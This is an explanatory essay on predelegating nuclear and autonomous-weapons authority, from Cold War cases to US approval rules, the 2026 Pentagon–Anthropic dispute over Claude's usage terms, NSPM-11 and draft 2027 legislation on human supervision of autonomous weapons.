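When John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, his national security adviser warned him that a commander who lost contact with Washington could start a nuclear war. To reduce the danger of an unauthorised launch, Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. During the Cuban missile crisis he had commanders reminded that nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy were not to be fired without his specific approval, even under attack. But he left Eisenhower's instructions in force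 in case of a surprise attack, and Lyndon Johnson renewed them with revisions in 1964.

The case of the Soviet submarine B-59 illustrates the danger of authorising nuclear use in advance. According to Leys, its officers had prior authority to use their nuclear torpedo without asking Moscow, though surviving accounts of their orders conflict. The authority was meant for use if the submarine was attacked, and the crew believed it was under attack. A weaker state may accept even more risk. A 2022 North Korean law, for example, provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system.

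The political scientist Peter Feaver described the problem as a choice between "always" and "never". Leaders want weapons that always work when they order an attack and never work when they don't. Delegation helps with the first goal but makes the second harder to achieve. Feaver expected states to delegate more if they feared a sudden strike on their leaders and trusted their officers. This fits Eisenhower, a former general, better than it fits Kennedy.

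In Fearon's model, delegation can even make peace more stable. In the second row of the table, A wins 65 percent of the time if it strikes first and 40 percent if B strikes first, and war costs each side 0.10, so no settlement is possible. If A gives its forces standing orders to fight on after losing contact, and this raises its chance of winning after B strikes first to 50 percent, B has less to gain from a surprise attack. Any settlement that gives A between 0.55 and 0.60 then holds.

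Standing orders that delegate the decision to attack to autonomous weapons create a risk of attacking by mistake. If the orders carried a 2 percent chance each week of an unwanted attack, the total risk over a ten-week crisis would be about 18 percent. The case for delegation depends on whether it prevents more wars than it starts, and nobody can measure either number in advance. Orders that take effect only after a confirmed enemy attack keep most of the benefit with much less of this risk.

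A leader who wants to strike first needs secrecy and exact timing to achieve surprise. Such a leader has good reason to keep tight control until the chosen hour and then release weapons that work without a radio link, and might never predelegate any authority. A leader who fears being struck first needs orders that are already in place and that depend on what the enemy does, and so might delegate a great deal of authority in advance even while hoping never to fight.

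An adversary can learn little from the weapons about which leader is in charge. A thousand drones on islands near China could be under orders to attack on a signal or on evidence that China has attacked. An adversary can't see the orders, which would settle the question. It can more easily see other signs, such as whether the drones have the range to reach inland air bases and whether their owner has scattered them to survive an attack.

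Research on leaders has mostly studied the decision to strike first separately from the decision to authorise autonomous weapons. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in 2017 that presidents' attitudes to risk affect whether they use unmanned weapons. No published study appears to have compared leaders' views on striking first with their willingness to authorise autonomous weapons. The historical cases suggest that the two are only weakly related, because fear of attack and eagerness to attack can both lead to delegation.

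### Who approves these weapons in the United States

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems governs decisions made long before a crisis. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again before it enters service, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

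Some weapons do not need this review, including most semi-autonomous ones and supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need, though not the legal check. Officials might ask for that waiver in a crisis over Taiwan, for example.

Approval to field a weapon does not include permission to use it. Anyone who authorises its use or operates it must also follow the rules of engagement, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The Belfer study explains that the commander of Indo-Pacific Command would draft those rules and the defense secretary would have to approve them. It adds that the president would probably also have to approve sending autonomous weapons to the waters around Taiwan. The new Autonomous Warfare Command would not obviously change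 this, because its mission is to build and supply unmanned forces. However, according to a November memo that Vincent obtained, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress fails to pass the necessary legislation.

Officials need to know how reliable these weapons are to judge them well. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small, and some projects were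 at an early stage, but a president who asked how often a weapon made mistakes might not get a good answer.

### The dispute with Anthropic and the rules of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

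Courts have disagreed over the case. In August, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

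The disagreement is partly about who should decide. The government does not want a private company to be able to restrict a weapon that a president has lawfully ordered into use. Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on each administration's view of what is lawful, and American law does not forbid fully autonomous weapons. Either way, a contract would be a weak restraint in a crisis, because other companies supply most of the software that guides drones and the government can change suppliers.

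The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 tries to prevent similar disputes. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policy, subject to temporary waivers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum makes commanders responsible for how they use AI and calls for an annual review of the autonomy directive.

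The memorandum also rescinded Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from removing people from decisions on nuclear use. A draft of the 2027 defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June, would put a similar prohibition into law by banning autonomy and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

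The Arms Control Association reports that, for conventional weapons, the committee's draft would turn the directive's review process into law and require a central record of failures and near misses. The draft would also require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out weapons meant to fight beyond radio contact, as the Red Cross's proposals would. Under a looser reading, a timer that ends the mission or an order to return when the signal is lost might be enough. Senators may not have intended the strict reading, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.
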